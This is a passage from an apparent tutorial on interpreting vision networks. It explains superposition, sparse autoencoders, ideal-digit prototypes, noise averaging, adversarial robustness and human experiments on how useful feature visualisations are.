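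If the bar and the loop appear together, their activations add up to (1, 0), and the reading for each is only 0.5. Sharing neurons therefore causes errors when features occur together. If each feature is rare, these errors are rare too, and the network can represent an extra feature.

The first neuron in this example is polysemantic, because the bar and the loop each give it a value of 0.5. Its value is highest, at 1, for an input that contains both, even if no real digit does. Searching along the direction (0.5, 0.87) instead returns the bar alone, because adding the loop would lower the result from 1 to 0.5.

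Neurons can also be polysemantic because a network's features don't align with its neurons, even if there are no more features than neurons, as Neel Nanda points out in his glossary (quoted in *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*). A suitable rotation would then be enough to separate the features, whereas no rotation is enough with superposition, because there are more features than axes.

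### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that looks for these directions. It approximates each list of activations x as a sum of learned directions d₁, d₂ and so on:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Here b is a constant list, and each f is the strength of one feature and is never negative. An encoder computes the strengths from x, and a decoder adds up the directions. Training reduces the error of the approximation plus a penalty on the strengths, so that only a few features are active for any one input. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), for example, turned lists of 768 activations into 8,192 features.

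The penalty favours directions that match what occurs in the data. In the example with two neurons, describing the top bar as one feature in the direction (0.5, 0.87) needs a strength of 1, while using one feature per neuron needs strengths of 0.5 and 0.87, which add up to 1.37. For the digit classifier, the training data would be the 64 lists of 16 activations from each training image, or 3.84 million lists.

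*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (Gorton, 2024) applied the method to five early layers of GoogLeNet, also known as InceptionV1. The network was already known for neurons that detect curves at particular orientations, but some orientations had no neuron. The autoencoder found features that filled several of these gaps. It also split a neuron that responds to curves in two very different orientations into two single-curve features and one double-curve feature. When Gorton increased the sparsity penalty, the double-curve feature became weaker and the single-curve features became stronger. The double-curve feature was therefore probably the result of imperfect separation, but the change also shows that the choice of penalty affects which features the method finds. Gorton presents these results as examples rather than as a systematic test.

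Other methods split the polysemantic unit itself. *DUNE* (2026) takes the inputs that strongly activate a unit and groups them by which units in the previous layer contributed to the activation. It then divides the unit's weights among several subunits, whose activations add up exactly to that of the original unit. If channel 5 of the digit classifier received its evidence for bars from four incoming channels and its evidence for loops from the other four, each of the two subunits would get 100 of the 200 weights. *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) turns one channel into several that each respond to one concept.

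Sparse autoencoders have become the main remedy for polysemantic units in vision models, according to *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026). Research on language models gives some reason for caution. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a certain type of neuron in these models provides a set of features as sparse as the autoencoders' features.

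### Picturing the new units

An autoencoder feature is a function of the image, like a neuron, so activation maximisation also works on it. The gradient passes back through the encoder and then through the network. *SALVE* does this with the penalties and random transformations that researchers use for neurons. Many recent autoencoders keep only the few strongest features for each input and set the rest to 0. A feature set to 0 has no gradient, so it is safer to use its value from before this step.

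Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2025), in *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features*, compared features with neurons. For each photograph, they chose the six units that contributed most to the classifier's decision. They then used MACO to generate an image that maximised the sum of the six activations. The table shows how often the classifier gave this image the same class as the photograph:

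| Network | Six neurons | Six autoencoder features |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 92% | 80% |
| ResNet-50 | 92% | 83% |
| ResNet-50, trained without labels | 79% | 48% |
| Vision transformer | 11% | 99% |
| Vision transformer, trained without labels | 8% | 89% |

The autoencoder greatly improved the results for the transformers but worsened them for all three convolutional networks. The test measures whether the image contains the evidence for a class, so it can't show whether each unit has a single meaning. Even so, the results give little reason to expect a small convolutional digit classifier to need an autoencoder for its preferred inputs to be useful.

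Zhou and colleagues tested more directly whether the images for a unit share one idea. In what they describe as a small pilot study, they generated sets of images for 100 random neurons and 100 random autoencoder features of a large vision network. The features averaged 2.90 on an automated rating, and the neurons averaged 2.24.

Many recent studies show real image patches instead. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) explains that whole images are often not enough because a feature in an early layer may be active in only one patch. In *NeuronEye*, Yan, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected the patches that activated each feature most and had another model write a short label for what the patches had in common. They discarded features that were active in too few images.

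These patches have the same weakness as other dataset examples, and it is worse in transformers. A neuron in the digit classifier's second convolution can't depend on anything outside its 14×14 square. In a transformer, information from the whole image can reach every patch, so the most active patch may not contain what activated the feature. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, used attribution to trace features back to the patches responsible for them. One feature that seemed to detect an open mouth also depended on the eyes and nose, so "roaring face" was a better description.

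## What an ideal digit is

The preferred input of one of the classifier's ten outputs is the ideal digit for that class. *PCACE* (2021), a method for ranking neurons by importance, uses the term "ideal image" and includes a set for MNIST. Other researchers speak of class prototypes. The ideal digit for class c is

x*_c = arg max (s_c(x) − λR(x)), over all permitted images x

where s_c is the score for the class, usually the logit or the log-probability, and R is a penalty. The phrase "the network's ideal 3" is therefore incomplete without the score, the permitted images and the penalty. In the earlier program, for example, these were the average logit under random transformations, images with pixels between 0 and 1, and the total variation penalty. Changing any of these choices may produce a different 3 from the same network.

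### Four different images of a 7

*An Overview of Computational Approaches for Interpretation Analysis* (2018) describes the prototype of a 5 as a "typical" image of that digit, in quotation marks. The quotation marks are needed, because an ideal digit is easy to confuse with three other images:

| Image | How to find it | Depends on the network? |
|---|---|---|
| Average training image | Average all the training 7s pixel by pixel | No |
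| Most typical example | Pick the real 7 that is closest to the other 7s | No |
| Most probable image | Find the peak of the probability density of 7s | No |
| Ideal digit | Search for the highest score for "7" | Yes |

Suppose 30% of writers put a bar across the stem of a 7, always in the same place. The average image then has a grey bar with a value of 0.3, although nobody drew a grey bar. The most typical example is probably a plain 7, with the quirks of one person's handwriting. The most probable image is likely a plain 7 too, but it need not be in the dataset. The ideal 7 might have a black bar. If the bar helps to tell 7s from 1s, adding it raises the score, even though most 7s don't have one.

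### The difference in one dimension

An example with a single number x in place of an image shows that the ideal input can lie far from its class even when the classifier makes no mistakes. Let class A follow a bell curve with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and class B a bell curve with mean −1 and the same standard deviation. Both classes are equally common. The ratio of their densities is

p(x|B) / p(x|A) = exp(−(x + 1)²/2 + (x − 1)²/2) = exp(−2x)

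so, by Bayes' rule, the correct probability of class A is

P(A|x) = p(x|A) / (p(x|A) + p(x|B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2x))

The difference between the two logits is 2x, which grows without limit as x grows. The probability keeps rising towards 1 and never reaches a maximum. The density of class A, however, is highest at x = 1:

| x | Probability of class A | Density of class A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.40 |
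| 3 | 0.998 | 0.054 |
| 5 | 0.99995 | 0.00013 |

At x = 5, the classifier correctly gives class A a very high probability, because class B hardly ever produces such a value. But values near 5 are also very rare in class A, about 3,000 times rarer than values near 1. Activation maximisation would still keep increasing x beyond 1.

Adding the log-density of the data, log p(x), corrects this. Bayes' rule also gives P(A|x) · p(x) = p(x|A) · P(A), and P(A) is ½ here, so

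log P(A|x) + log p(x) = log p(x|A) + log ½

The constant doesn't affect the position of the maximum, which is now at x = 1, the peak of class A. Neither term on the left has its maximum there, since the log-probability has no maximum and p(x) is highest at 0, halfway between the two classes.

A penalty on the size of the input is a cruder remedy. Maximising log P(A|x) − λx² gives the x that satisfies 1/(1 + exp(2x)) = λx. With λ = 0.01 the optimum is 1.96, and with λ = 0.25 it is 0.74. The optimum is 1 only if λ is about 0.12, and choosing that λ requires already knowing that the optimum should be 1.

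For real digits, both terms are approximations. The network's probabilities may be wrong, especially far from the training images, and nobody knows the true density of handwriting. Even with the true density, the result would be the most probable 7, which in 784 dimensions can be very atypical, like the image of all zeros in the earlier example.

### How the density model changes the prototype

In *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, Montavon, Samek and Müller call the density model p(x) the "expert" and distinguish four cases, a to d, by how closely it fits the data. Holzinger, Biemann and colleagues (2017), in *What do we need to build explainable AI systems*, describe case a as having no expert, which leaves only the class probability to maximise. In case b, the expert slightly underfits the data and might, for instance, only favour images with natural colours.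 Case c lies between b and d. In case d, the expert overfits, and the search in effect maximises the expert itself.

Each case has a counterpart in one dimension:

| Case | Density model | Optimum |
|---|---|---|
| a | None | No finite optimum |
| b | One bell curve with the mean and variance of all the data | 0.74 |
| c | The true density | 1 |
| d | A narrow spike at every training example | A training example |

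In case d, suppose that two training examples lie at 0.4 and all the others lie well apart. The spike at 0.4 is then twice as high as the rest. The classifier gives class A a probability of 0.69 there, so multiplying relative height by probability gives 2 × 0.69 = 1.38. The result at any other spike is at most 1, since no probability exceeds 1. The optimum is therefore 0.4, and it would stay there even if the classifier gave absurd answers everywhere except near 0.4.

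Montavon, Samek and Müller advise against an overfitted expert when the aim is to check a model, because it could hide the model's failures. A slightly underfitted one can be enough. When the aim is to learn about a class that the network already predicts correctly, they consider underfitting the greater danger, since the prototype may then lie far from any real example. A researcher checking a digit classifier for faults should therefore use a different prior from one studying what its 7s have in common.

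They also compared three kinds of prototype for a three-layer network trained on MNIST. One search penalised the squared distance from the average training image of the class. Another used a Gaussian restricted Boltzmann machine, a density model that combines a bell curve with learned features. In the third, a small generator turned a list of numbers, called a code, into an image, and the search penalised the code's distance from the class average. The network classified all the prototypes with full certainty, but only those from the density model and the generator looked sharp and realistic.

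The network's certainty therefore gives no reason to prefer one kind of prototype over another. Two of the three penalties also contain information about the class that doesn't come from the network. If λ is large enough, penalising the distance from the average 7 produces the average 7, whatever the network has learned. The earlier control with an untrained network would reveal this.

### What a classifier needs to learn

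Published ideal digits range from the static in the fooling images to neat handwriting, depending on the constraints. The difference is partly due to the search, but training a classifier to separate the classes also does little to make it learn the whole shape of a digit.

The one-dimensional example extends to many pixels. Suppose that every pixel varies independently around its class average with the same variance σ². The difference between the logits of an accurate classifier for 3s and 8s is then

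S_3 − S_8 = Σᵢ (μ3ᵢ − μ8ᵢ) · xᵢ / σ² + constant

where μ3ᵢ and μ8ᵢ are the average values of pixel i in the two classes. Let σ² be 0.1. A pixel on the right-hand curve, with an average of 0.8 in both classes, has a weight of 0. A pixel on the left, with an average of 0.1 in 3s and 0.7 in 8s, has a weight of −6. These weights explain why, as mentioned earlier, an image that maximises S_3 − S_8 needs blank paper on the left but not the curves of a 3. Real pixels aren't independent, but a real classifier has the same freedom to ignore whatever the classes share.

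A pixel in an ideal digit may be blank because ink there would lower the score, or because ink there would make no difference and a penalty removed it. The gradient of the score at the finished image helps to tell these cases apart. If it is strongly negative at a blank pixel, the network responds to the absence of ink. If it is close to zero, a little ink there would barely change the score.

With ten classes, the right-hand curve becomes useful again because it separates 3s from 1s and 4s. An ideal digit should therefore become more complete as the number of rival classes grows. Punjabi and Katsaggelos (2017), in *Visualization of Feature Evolution During Convolutional Neural Network Training*, found something similar with photographs. They trained a large network, VGG-16, to distinguish only tree frogs, flamingos, pool tables and hamburgers. At 83% accuracy, its class images showed green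 lines for the frog, pink shapes for the flamingo and horizontal coloured lines for the pool table. At 93%, the images were more complex but still hardly resembled their classes. The same kind of network trained on 1,000 classes produced images with frogs' eyes, flamingos' necks, pool balls and hamburger buns.

The 1,000-class network had also trained on far more photographs, which could account for the difference. A third network helps separate the two effects. It started with the weights of the 1,000-class network and then trained on the four classes. Its images were more detailed than those of the network trained only on the four classes, but less detailed than those of the 1,000-class network. This suggests that both the data and the task matter. The evidence is limited because Punjabi and Katsaggelos judged the images by eye and had only one network of each kind.

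Training also doesn't teach a classifier to be uncertain about images that never occur in it. 3Blue1Brown's *Analyzing our neural network* examines a network with two hidden layers of 16 neurons that classifies about 96% of new digits correctly. The network confidently classifies an image of random noise as a 5, because its training included only clear, centred digits and never rewarded uncertainty. Its first-layer weights form loose blobs instead of edges. The network can recognise digits, but this doesn't enable it to draw them.

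### Averaging noise instead of following the gradient

Random noise offers a way to estimate what a classifier looks for without computing gradients. Borji and Lin (2019), in *White Noise Analysis of Neural Networks*, borrowed the technique from research on human vision. They generated a million images of 28×28 random pixels, recorded which digit a network assigned to each, and averaged the images that received the same label. An image that happens to be slightly darker where a 3 has ink is slightly more likely to get the label "3". Averaging all the images with that label removes the random variation and leaves what they have in common.

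For a single linear neuron, the average is easy to calculate. If the earlier neuron with weights (3, −4) receives noise in which each pixel follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the average of all inputs that give a positive activation is about (0.48, −0.64). This average points in the same direction as the weights and the best input with norm 1, (0.6, −0.8).

For the digit classifier, the whole method takes a few lines:

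```python
sums, counts = torch.zeros(10, 784), torch.zeros(10)
with torch.no_grad():                                # no gradients needed
    for batch in range(1000):
        noise = torch.rand(1000, 1, 28, 28)          # 1,000 noise images
        labels = net(noise).argmax(dim=1)            # only the answers
        sums.index_add_(0, labels, noise.flatten(1))
        counts += torch.bincount(labels, minlength=10)
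averages = sums / counts.clamp(min=1)[:, None] - 0.5  # 0 = no preference
```

Borji and Lin's main network had two convolutions, two pooling layers and one linear layer, like the digit classifier here, and was 99.2% accurate. They found the averages for 0 to 7 very easy to identify. The averages began to look like digits with only 10,000 noise images. When they fed the averages back into the network, it classified all of them correctly except the 8, which it labelled "2".

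The network had labelled most of the noise "8". Borji and Lin suggest that an 8 shares much of its structure with other digits. The average for "8" can't show much, because the average of most of the noise must be close to the average of all the noise, which is an even grey.

To measure how much information the averages contain, they used them as templates. For each MNIST test image, they calculated its dot product with all ten templates and chose the digit with the highest result. They did the same with three other sets of templates, two of which came from logistic regression, a linear classifier with 92.5% accuracy. Guessing would give 10%:

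| Templates | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Noise averages from the convolutional network | 25.8% |
| Noise averages from logistic regression | 47.6% |
| Average training images | 63.1% |
| Weights of the logistic regression | 83.8% |

The noise averages from logistic regression didn't resemble digits, yet they classified almost twice as many test images correctly as the readable averages from the convolutional network. So a template's resemblance to a digit is a poor guide to how much of the classifier it captures. A single template per class can describe most of what a linear classifier does, but a network with ReLU and max-pooling uses different effective weights for different images. An average over noise reflects the weights it uses for noise.

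Borji and Lin suggest that the readable averages may mean that convolutional networks extract features as human vision does. Their results on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, make this doubtful, because the averages from a convolutional network did not resemble the classes. Borji and Lin think this may be because the objects in CIFAR-10 are less well aligned than MNIST digits.

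They also made noise from combinations of wave-like patterns fitted to the training images. The averages then looked more like digits, and the templates' accuracy rose to 35.5%. But this noise already contained faint traces of digits, so it acted as an image prior.

For two classes, Borji and Lin subtracted one class's average from the other's. They did this for a network that distinguishes 1s from 7s, using about 10 million images, many of them mixtures of a digit and noise. In the resulting map, ink in positive regions favours "1" and ink in negative regions favours "7". Unlike an ideal digit, the map shows at a glance which ink is harmful and which is irrelevant.

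The noise average is a useful check on an ideal digit because it doesn't use the gradient. If a stroke appears in both the ideal 3 and the noise average for "3", it can't be caused by the way max-pooling passes gradients back. If the stroke appears only in the ideal 3, the result is harder to interpret, because the network may respond to that stroke only when the rest of a digit is present.

### Networks trained to resist small changes

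Some networks give recognisable class images with almost no image prior. Their training prepares them for adversarial examples, which are images with a change too small for people to notice that nevertheless makes a network give the wrong answer. Ordinary training adjusts the parameters θ to reduce the loss L on each image x with label y. Adversarial training reduces the loss on the worst nearby image instead:

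minimise over θ the average of max L(θ, x + δ, y), over all changes δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

In each training step, the program first follows the input gradient to find a small change δ to the image that raises the loss as much as possible, then adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss on the altered image. Networks trained this way are called robust.

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) explain the effect with a simple model in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*. An input has one strong feature, which agrees with the label 95% of the time, and many weak features, which are only slightly correlated with it. In an example with 784 weak features, each follows a bell curve with a mean of 0.107 in the direction of the label and a standard deviation of 1. A single weak feature gives the right answer only 54% of the time. The average of all 784 has the same mean but a standard deviation of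 1/28, or about 0.036, so it is right 99.9% of the time. Ordinary training therefore favours the weak features over the strong one.

An adversary can shift every weak feature by 0.214 in the wrong direction. This shift is small compared with the features' normal variation, but it reverses the sign of their average, and the accuracy of a classifier that relies on them falls to about 0.1%. A classifier that uses the strong feature stays at 95%, so adversarial training favours that classifier.

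The model may also explain why the ideal images differ. For the ordinary classifier, the search raises the score by changing hundreds of weak features slightly, which would look like static. For the robust classifier, it has to change the strong feature. Tsipras and colleagues found the same tendency in linear classifiers trained to tell 5s from 7s in MNIST. The ordinary classifier gave weight even to pixels only weakly related to the label, while the robust one ignored them.

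Tsipras and colleagues then displayed the input gradients of larger networks trained on MNIST and on two collections of photographs. The ordinary networks' gradients looked like noise, while the robust networks' gradients lined up with edges and other visible parts of the object. When they started from a test image and followed the gradient much further than in training, the images made with robust networks often looked like another class. Those made with ordinary networks still looked like the original with noise added.

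*Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues, 2019) applied activation maximisation to neurons in the last hidden layer of robust and ordinary ResNet-50s, without any penalty, blurring or random transformations. The robust network's images showed recognisable features, which were consistent across starting images and also appeared in the test images that most activated the same neurons. The ordinary network's images usually looked meaningless and often resembled the starting image.

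The two networks had the same architecture and Engstrom and colleagues used the same search on both, so pooling and strided convolutions can't fully explain the ordinary network's noise. The learned weights must also contribute. Another of their experiments supports this. They adjusted one photograph until its activations in the last hidden layer nearly matched those of a second, unrelated photograph. The result still looked almost exactly like the first photograph when they used the ordinary network, but came to resemble the second when they used the robust one. An ordinary network's activations can therefore indicate one object while a person sees another, so an ideal digit need not contain a visible digit.

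Engstrom and colleagues describe adversarial training as a prior on the features that a network learns. Unlike an image prior, it doesn't require steering the search, and every visible detail comes from the network. But the image reflects the adversarially trained network. If we retrained the digit classifier this way and got a beautiful 3, we would still not know what the original classifier detects.

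Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, went further and used a robust classifier to generate photographs of whole classes. Each search began with a random image drawn from a bell curve fitted to the class's training photographs, so the starting image already contained some information about the class. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the results had an Inception Score of 259, compared with 233 for BigGAN, a leading generator at the time. This score is higher when the images are varied and another network classifies them confidently. However, the robust classifier's images did much worse on a measure of distance from real photographs, at 36.0 compared with BigGAN's 7.4.

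Santurkar and colleagues think their images are essentially adversarial examples, which also raise the confidence of other networks and so inflate the Inception Score. The classifier that produced the images was only 45% accurate. They also warn that a robust classifier trained on too simple a task may learn little about the objects. This is consistent with the results for four classes.

*Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) used robust gradients to steer a diffusion model and got better images than with an ordinary classifier. But *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020), a survey, points out that claims of agreement between robust networks and human vision are based mostly on pictures like these. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) compared nine robust networks with recordings from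 the visual cortex of macaques, and found that the networks' responses closely resembled one another but not those of the monkeys.

In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested directly whether robust classifiers agree with people. They paired four robust ImageNet classifiers with one another and searched a generator for images that the two classifiers in a pair would confidently assign to different classes. Sixty people then chose between the two classes for a total of 1,008 images. Each classifier agreed with people's choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time, while the majority choice of the other participants matched a person's choice about 86% of the time.

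The average over all four classifiers had to be 50%, because the two classifiers always disagreed and a participant who agreed with one therefore disagreed with the other. But each classifier's own figure was also near 50%, which shows that people didn't side with any one of the four. A more informative comparison is with 17 other robust classifiers that played no part in making the images. They agreed with participants 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time.

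Reznik and colleagues also describe an earlier study by Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte, who searched pixel space directly for images that two MNIST or CIFAR-10 classifiers would label differently. When both classifiers were robust, people often couldn't recognise anything in the images. A robust digit classifier can therefore have a readable ideal 7 and still confidently label a shapeless image "7".

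### Stronger than a real example

In the one-dimensional example, the logit difference is 2 at the peak of class A and 8 at x = 4. An input that excites a unit more than the real examples do is called a super-stimulus. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, give an example from TRIBE v2, a model of the human brain. It uses the activations of a video network to predict the response a brain scanner would measure in each part of the cortex when a person sees an image or video.

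Bladon and Bent searched for still images that would activate chosen regions, one of which was the fusiform face area, a region that responds more to faces than to other objects. To keep the images specific, they maximised the predicted response of the region minus the average response of the rest of the cortex. All five runs for the face area produced parts of faces, such as eyes, noses and jaws. The table gives the predicted response of the region, where 0 is its average level:

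| Image | Predicted response |
|---|---|
| Random noise | −0.020 |
| Drawing of a face | 0.039 |
| Photograph of a face | 0.080 |
| Optimised image | 0.339 |

The model predicted a response to the optimised image about four times as high as its response to the photograph. Bladon and Bent conclude that feature visualisation produces super-stimuli "rather than canonical exemplars". They used only one photograph and one drawing, so the factor of four is rough, and another photograph might have scored higher. They also didn't test the predictions by scanning people as they looked at the images.

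For the digit classifier, we can make a much more thorough comparison by computing the logit for "3" for each of the roughly one thousand 3s in the test set. We then compare the median and the highest value with the logit of the ideal 3. If the median is 9, the highest is 15 and the ideal 3 reaches 40, the image exaggerates the features the network detects, and no real 3 in the set has a logit close to its own. Without a penalty or random transformations, a search that works properly should find a logit at least as high as the highest among the real 3s. A penalty can leave the ideal 3 with a lower logit than some real 3s. In the one-dimensional example with λ = 0.25, the logit difference is 1.48 at the optimum but 2 at the peak of class A.

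A higher activation doesn't necessarily make an image easier to recognise. When Bladon and Bent allowed colour, the predicted response rose only from 0.339 to 0.343, but fine coloured texture appeared over the face. The run with the highest predicted response for the face area was not clearly the most face-like. They therefore recommend choosing representative images by eye from several runs, and their main figure includes the clearest face they obtained, although it didn't have the highest response. Choosing by eye favours images that match what the researcher expected to find, so it is safer to show all the runs alongside the chosen image.

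## How far the images can be trusted

A preferred input may help people predict how a neuron will respond to new images. It may also show how the network processes ordinary images, but that is a separate claim. A person could learn from a rough cartoon of a dog that a neuron responds to dogs, even if the early layers processed the cartoon very differently from a photograph. An image that the network processed exactly like a photograph could still be too cluttered for anyone to interpret. Researchers have therefore studied people's predictions through experiments, and the network's processing by comparing activations layer by layer.

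### Choosing between two photographs

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested how well people could predict which images activate channels of GoogLeNet. In each trial, a participant saw two photographs, one that activated a channel very strongly and one that activated it very weakly, and had to say which was which. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The screen also showed nine reference images that strongly activated the channel and nine that activated it as little as possible. The references were synthetic images made with the method from *Feature Visualization* in some trials and dataset examples in others.

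The ten participants chose correctly in 82% of trials with synthetic references and in 92% with dataset examples. Without references, they were close to chance. When they answered correctly, they were about 3.7 seconds faster and more often very confident with dataset examples than with synthetic references.

A second experiment, with 23 people, varied the number of reference images. With one strongly activating image and no weak ones, accuracy was 64% for synthetic images and 73% for dataset examples. With nine strong and nine weak images, it was 72% for synthetic images and 91% for dataset examples. The 72% is ten points lower than in the first experiment, so the exact accuracy for synthetic images is uncertain, but people did better with dataset examples under every condition. People who knew about convolutional networks did no better than people who didn't. Channels that *Feature Visualization*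 had picked out as especially interpretable were slightly easier than random ones, but not significantly so.

The test seems to favour dataset examples because participants also chose between two photographs, and could match them to the examples by colour or background. Borowski and colleagues reply that explanations are mainly needed for natural inputs, which is reasonable if the aim is to predict how a network responds to photographs. The experiment can't show which reference images are better for unusual inputs, such as a digit with a stroke in the margin.

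The trials were also as easy as the researchers could make them, since each one compared the photographs that activated a channel most strongly with those that activated it least. Most other pairs of photographs would be harder to tell apart, so the percentages are close to the best that people could achieve with these images.

### Predicting the effect of covering part of an image

Synthetic images might have an advantage that the task of choosing between two photographs doesn't measure. Dataset examples often can't separate things that occur together, like the bird and the branch in the earlier example or a dog's eyes and its face, but an optimised image might contain only the eyes.

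In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues tested this by making two copies of a photograph that strongly activated a channel and covering part of each with a plain square. The square was 90×90 pixels, about a sixth of the area of GoogLeNet's 224×224 input. They placed it where it left the activation as low as possible in one copy and as high as possible in the other. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the channel more. With the digit classifier, one copy of a 7 might have its bar covered, and the other might have the foot of its stem covered.

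Each of five groups had 50 online participants, who made 18 choices each, and each group saw a different kind of reference image. The two first authors also completed every version of the task, as an estimate of how well a person could do:

| References | Online participants | First authors |
|---|---|---|
| Nine synthetic images | 67% | 69% |
| Nine dataset examples | 67% | 73% |
| Five dataset examples and four synthetic images | 67% | 68% |
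| Dataset examples, blurred outside the most important patch | 66% | 70% |
| None | 60% | 62% |

All four kinds of reference helped a little, and none helped the online participants significantly more than the others. Even without references, people did better than chance, probably because some parts of a photograph look more important than others. Two simple rules do just as well as people without references. Always choosing the copy in which the square hides less of the main object is right 63% of the time, and so is always choosing the copy in which it hides the more uniform region. The synthetic images therefore added only about four percentage points to what a person could score by ignoring the channel.

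Part of the difficulty came from the task. The square had a fixed size and shape, so it often couldn't cover exactly the part that mattered. In some trials the two copies also had similar activations, and participants tended to do better when the difference was larger. The recipe may matter too, since MACO's images helped more than those from the *Feature Visualization* recipe in the experiment with 174 people described earlier, which used a similar task.

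### Larger and newer networks

GoogLeNet is an old and fairly small network. A larger one might be easier to interpret, because it has more neurons and so less need for superposition. Networks trained on more images also make decisions more like people's, which could mean they rely on features people recognise.

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* tested these ideas on nine networks, again asking people to choose between two photographs. The networks ranged from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, a newer convolutional network with 89 million. Some had learned from about a million photographs and others from 400 million. More than 1,900 online participants gave over 130,000 answers about 767 units, and 30 people judged each unit.

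With dataset examples as references, accuracy was around 80% for every network, and most differences between networks were not significant. ConvNeXt and the vision transformers scored lower than GoogLeNet. Synthetic images were less helpful than dataset examples for every network tested with both. The study included no synthetic images for the transformers because there was no generally accepted way to make them.

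With synthetic images, the more accurate networks tended to have lower scores. This may reflect the method more than the networks, since researchers had developed it mainly on GoogLeNet. For the other networks, the study adjusted only the number of steps and the weight of the diversity term.

One of the nine networks was a ResNet-50 with adversarial training. Synthetic images helped people significantly more with this network than with an ordinary ResNet-50, which fits the earlier finding that robust networks give recognisable images without an image prior. Dataset examples were far more helpful than synthetic images, even for the robust network.

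The scores of around 80% also came from the easiest possible trials. When the researchers chose photographs with less extreme activations, accuracy fell sharply. Evidently, a person who can tell the photographs that activate a channel most from those that activate it least can't necessarily predict its response to an ordinary photograph.

### Answering by elimination

Participants may answer correctly without understanding what the channel detects. Suppose the weakly activating references for a channel of the digit classifier are all 1s, and the choice is between a 1 and an 8. A participant can answer correctly just by ruling out the 1. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* raises this objection to the experiments above and tests it on two of the nine networks.

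The control experiment kept the weak references but replaced the strong ones with photographs from the middle of the channel's ranking, at position 25,000 out of 50,000, which contain almost no information about what activates it. If people had been relying on the strong references, accuracy should have dropped to chance, which is 50%. Accuracy was significantly above chance for both models, at 60.0% for ResNet-50 (2,480 trials with 62 people) and 53.6% for ViT-B/32, a vision transformer (1,840 trials with 46 people).

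This affects comparisons between networks. In the original study, ResNet-50 scored 83% and ViT-B/32 scored 80%. But ResNet-50 is 23 points above its new baseline and ViT-B/32 is more than 26 points above its own, which reverses the order. The reversal depends on subtracting the baselines, however. As a fraction of the distance from baseline to 100%, the gains are 23/40 for ResNet-50 and 26.4/46.4 for ViT-B/32, or about 57% for both. The safest conclusion is that a three-point difference between the original scores means very little.

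The control used only dataset examples, so it doesn't show how much elimination helps people who see synthetic images. Elimination from the weak references also can't explain why dataset examples did better in the study by Borowski and colleagues, because they did better even when participants saw no weak references.

*Capability ≠ Interpretability* then replaces the choice between two photographs with tasks that people cannot solve by elimination. Participants studied a MACO image of a feature, nine dataset examples, and heatmaps showing where the feature was active in each example. They then either clicked where they expected the feature to be active in a new photograph or described the feature in their own words.

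The score for a click depends on how the activation at that point ranks among all points of the photograph. Let p be the share of points with a lower or equal activation, and p_μ the same share for a point with average activation. An average point scores 0.5, and above it the score is

s = 0.5 + 0.5 · (p − p_μ) / (1 − p_μ)

If an average point ranks above 60% of the photograph and the participant clicks on one that ranks above 90%, the score is 0.5 + 0.5 · 0.3/0.4 ≈ 0.88. Fixing the average at 0.5 makes it fairer to compare features active in a small spot with features active almost everywhere.

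The study covered six vision transformers and analysed about 13,400 answers from 377 people. All the units were features from sparse autoencoders. ViT-S and ViT-B had learned from labelled photographs. The other four are foundation models, which learn from very large collections and serve as a basis for many different tasks. CLIP and SigLIP learn from images paired with text, while DINOv2 and DINOv3 learn from images alone. In the table, the click score is out of 100, agreement measures how similar different people's descriptions of a feature were, and confidence is on a scale from 1 to 5:

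| Network | Click score | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 86.0 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| ViT-S | 80.3 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.443 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.433 | 3.68 |

People were most confident about DINOv2's features, although they were worst at locating them and agreed least about what they were. People's confidence that they understand an image is therefore poor evidence that they understand the feature.

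The foundation models all scored lower than ViT-B, which is the same size. Features were easier to locate in networks where activity was concentrated in small areas, with a correlation of 0.91. ImageNet accuracy did not correlate significantly with the scores, but six networks are too few to rule out a correlation. Every participant saw the MACO image, the dataset examples and the heatmaps together, so the results can't show how much the MACO image contributed.

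### Whether the network processes both kinds of image alike

The human studies measure what people can guess, not whether a synthetic crocodile and a photograph of one activate the "crocodile" output in the same way. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) compared the two kinds of image throughout GoogLeNet. They reasoned that if both follow the same path through the network, they should activate roughly the same neurons in each layer.

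Their measure was Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order of the activations and ignores their size. Suppose a layer has four neurons. A real 7 gives them activations of 9, 5, 2 and 0, and the ideal 7 gives them 30, 4, 6 and 1. The ranks are 1, 2, 3, 4 for the real digit and 1, 3, 2, 4 for the ideal one. Two ranks differ by 1, so the squared differences add up to 2, and with n = 4 neurons the correlation is

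r = 1 − 6 · 2 / (n(n² − 1)) = 1 − 12/60 = 0.8

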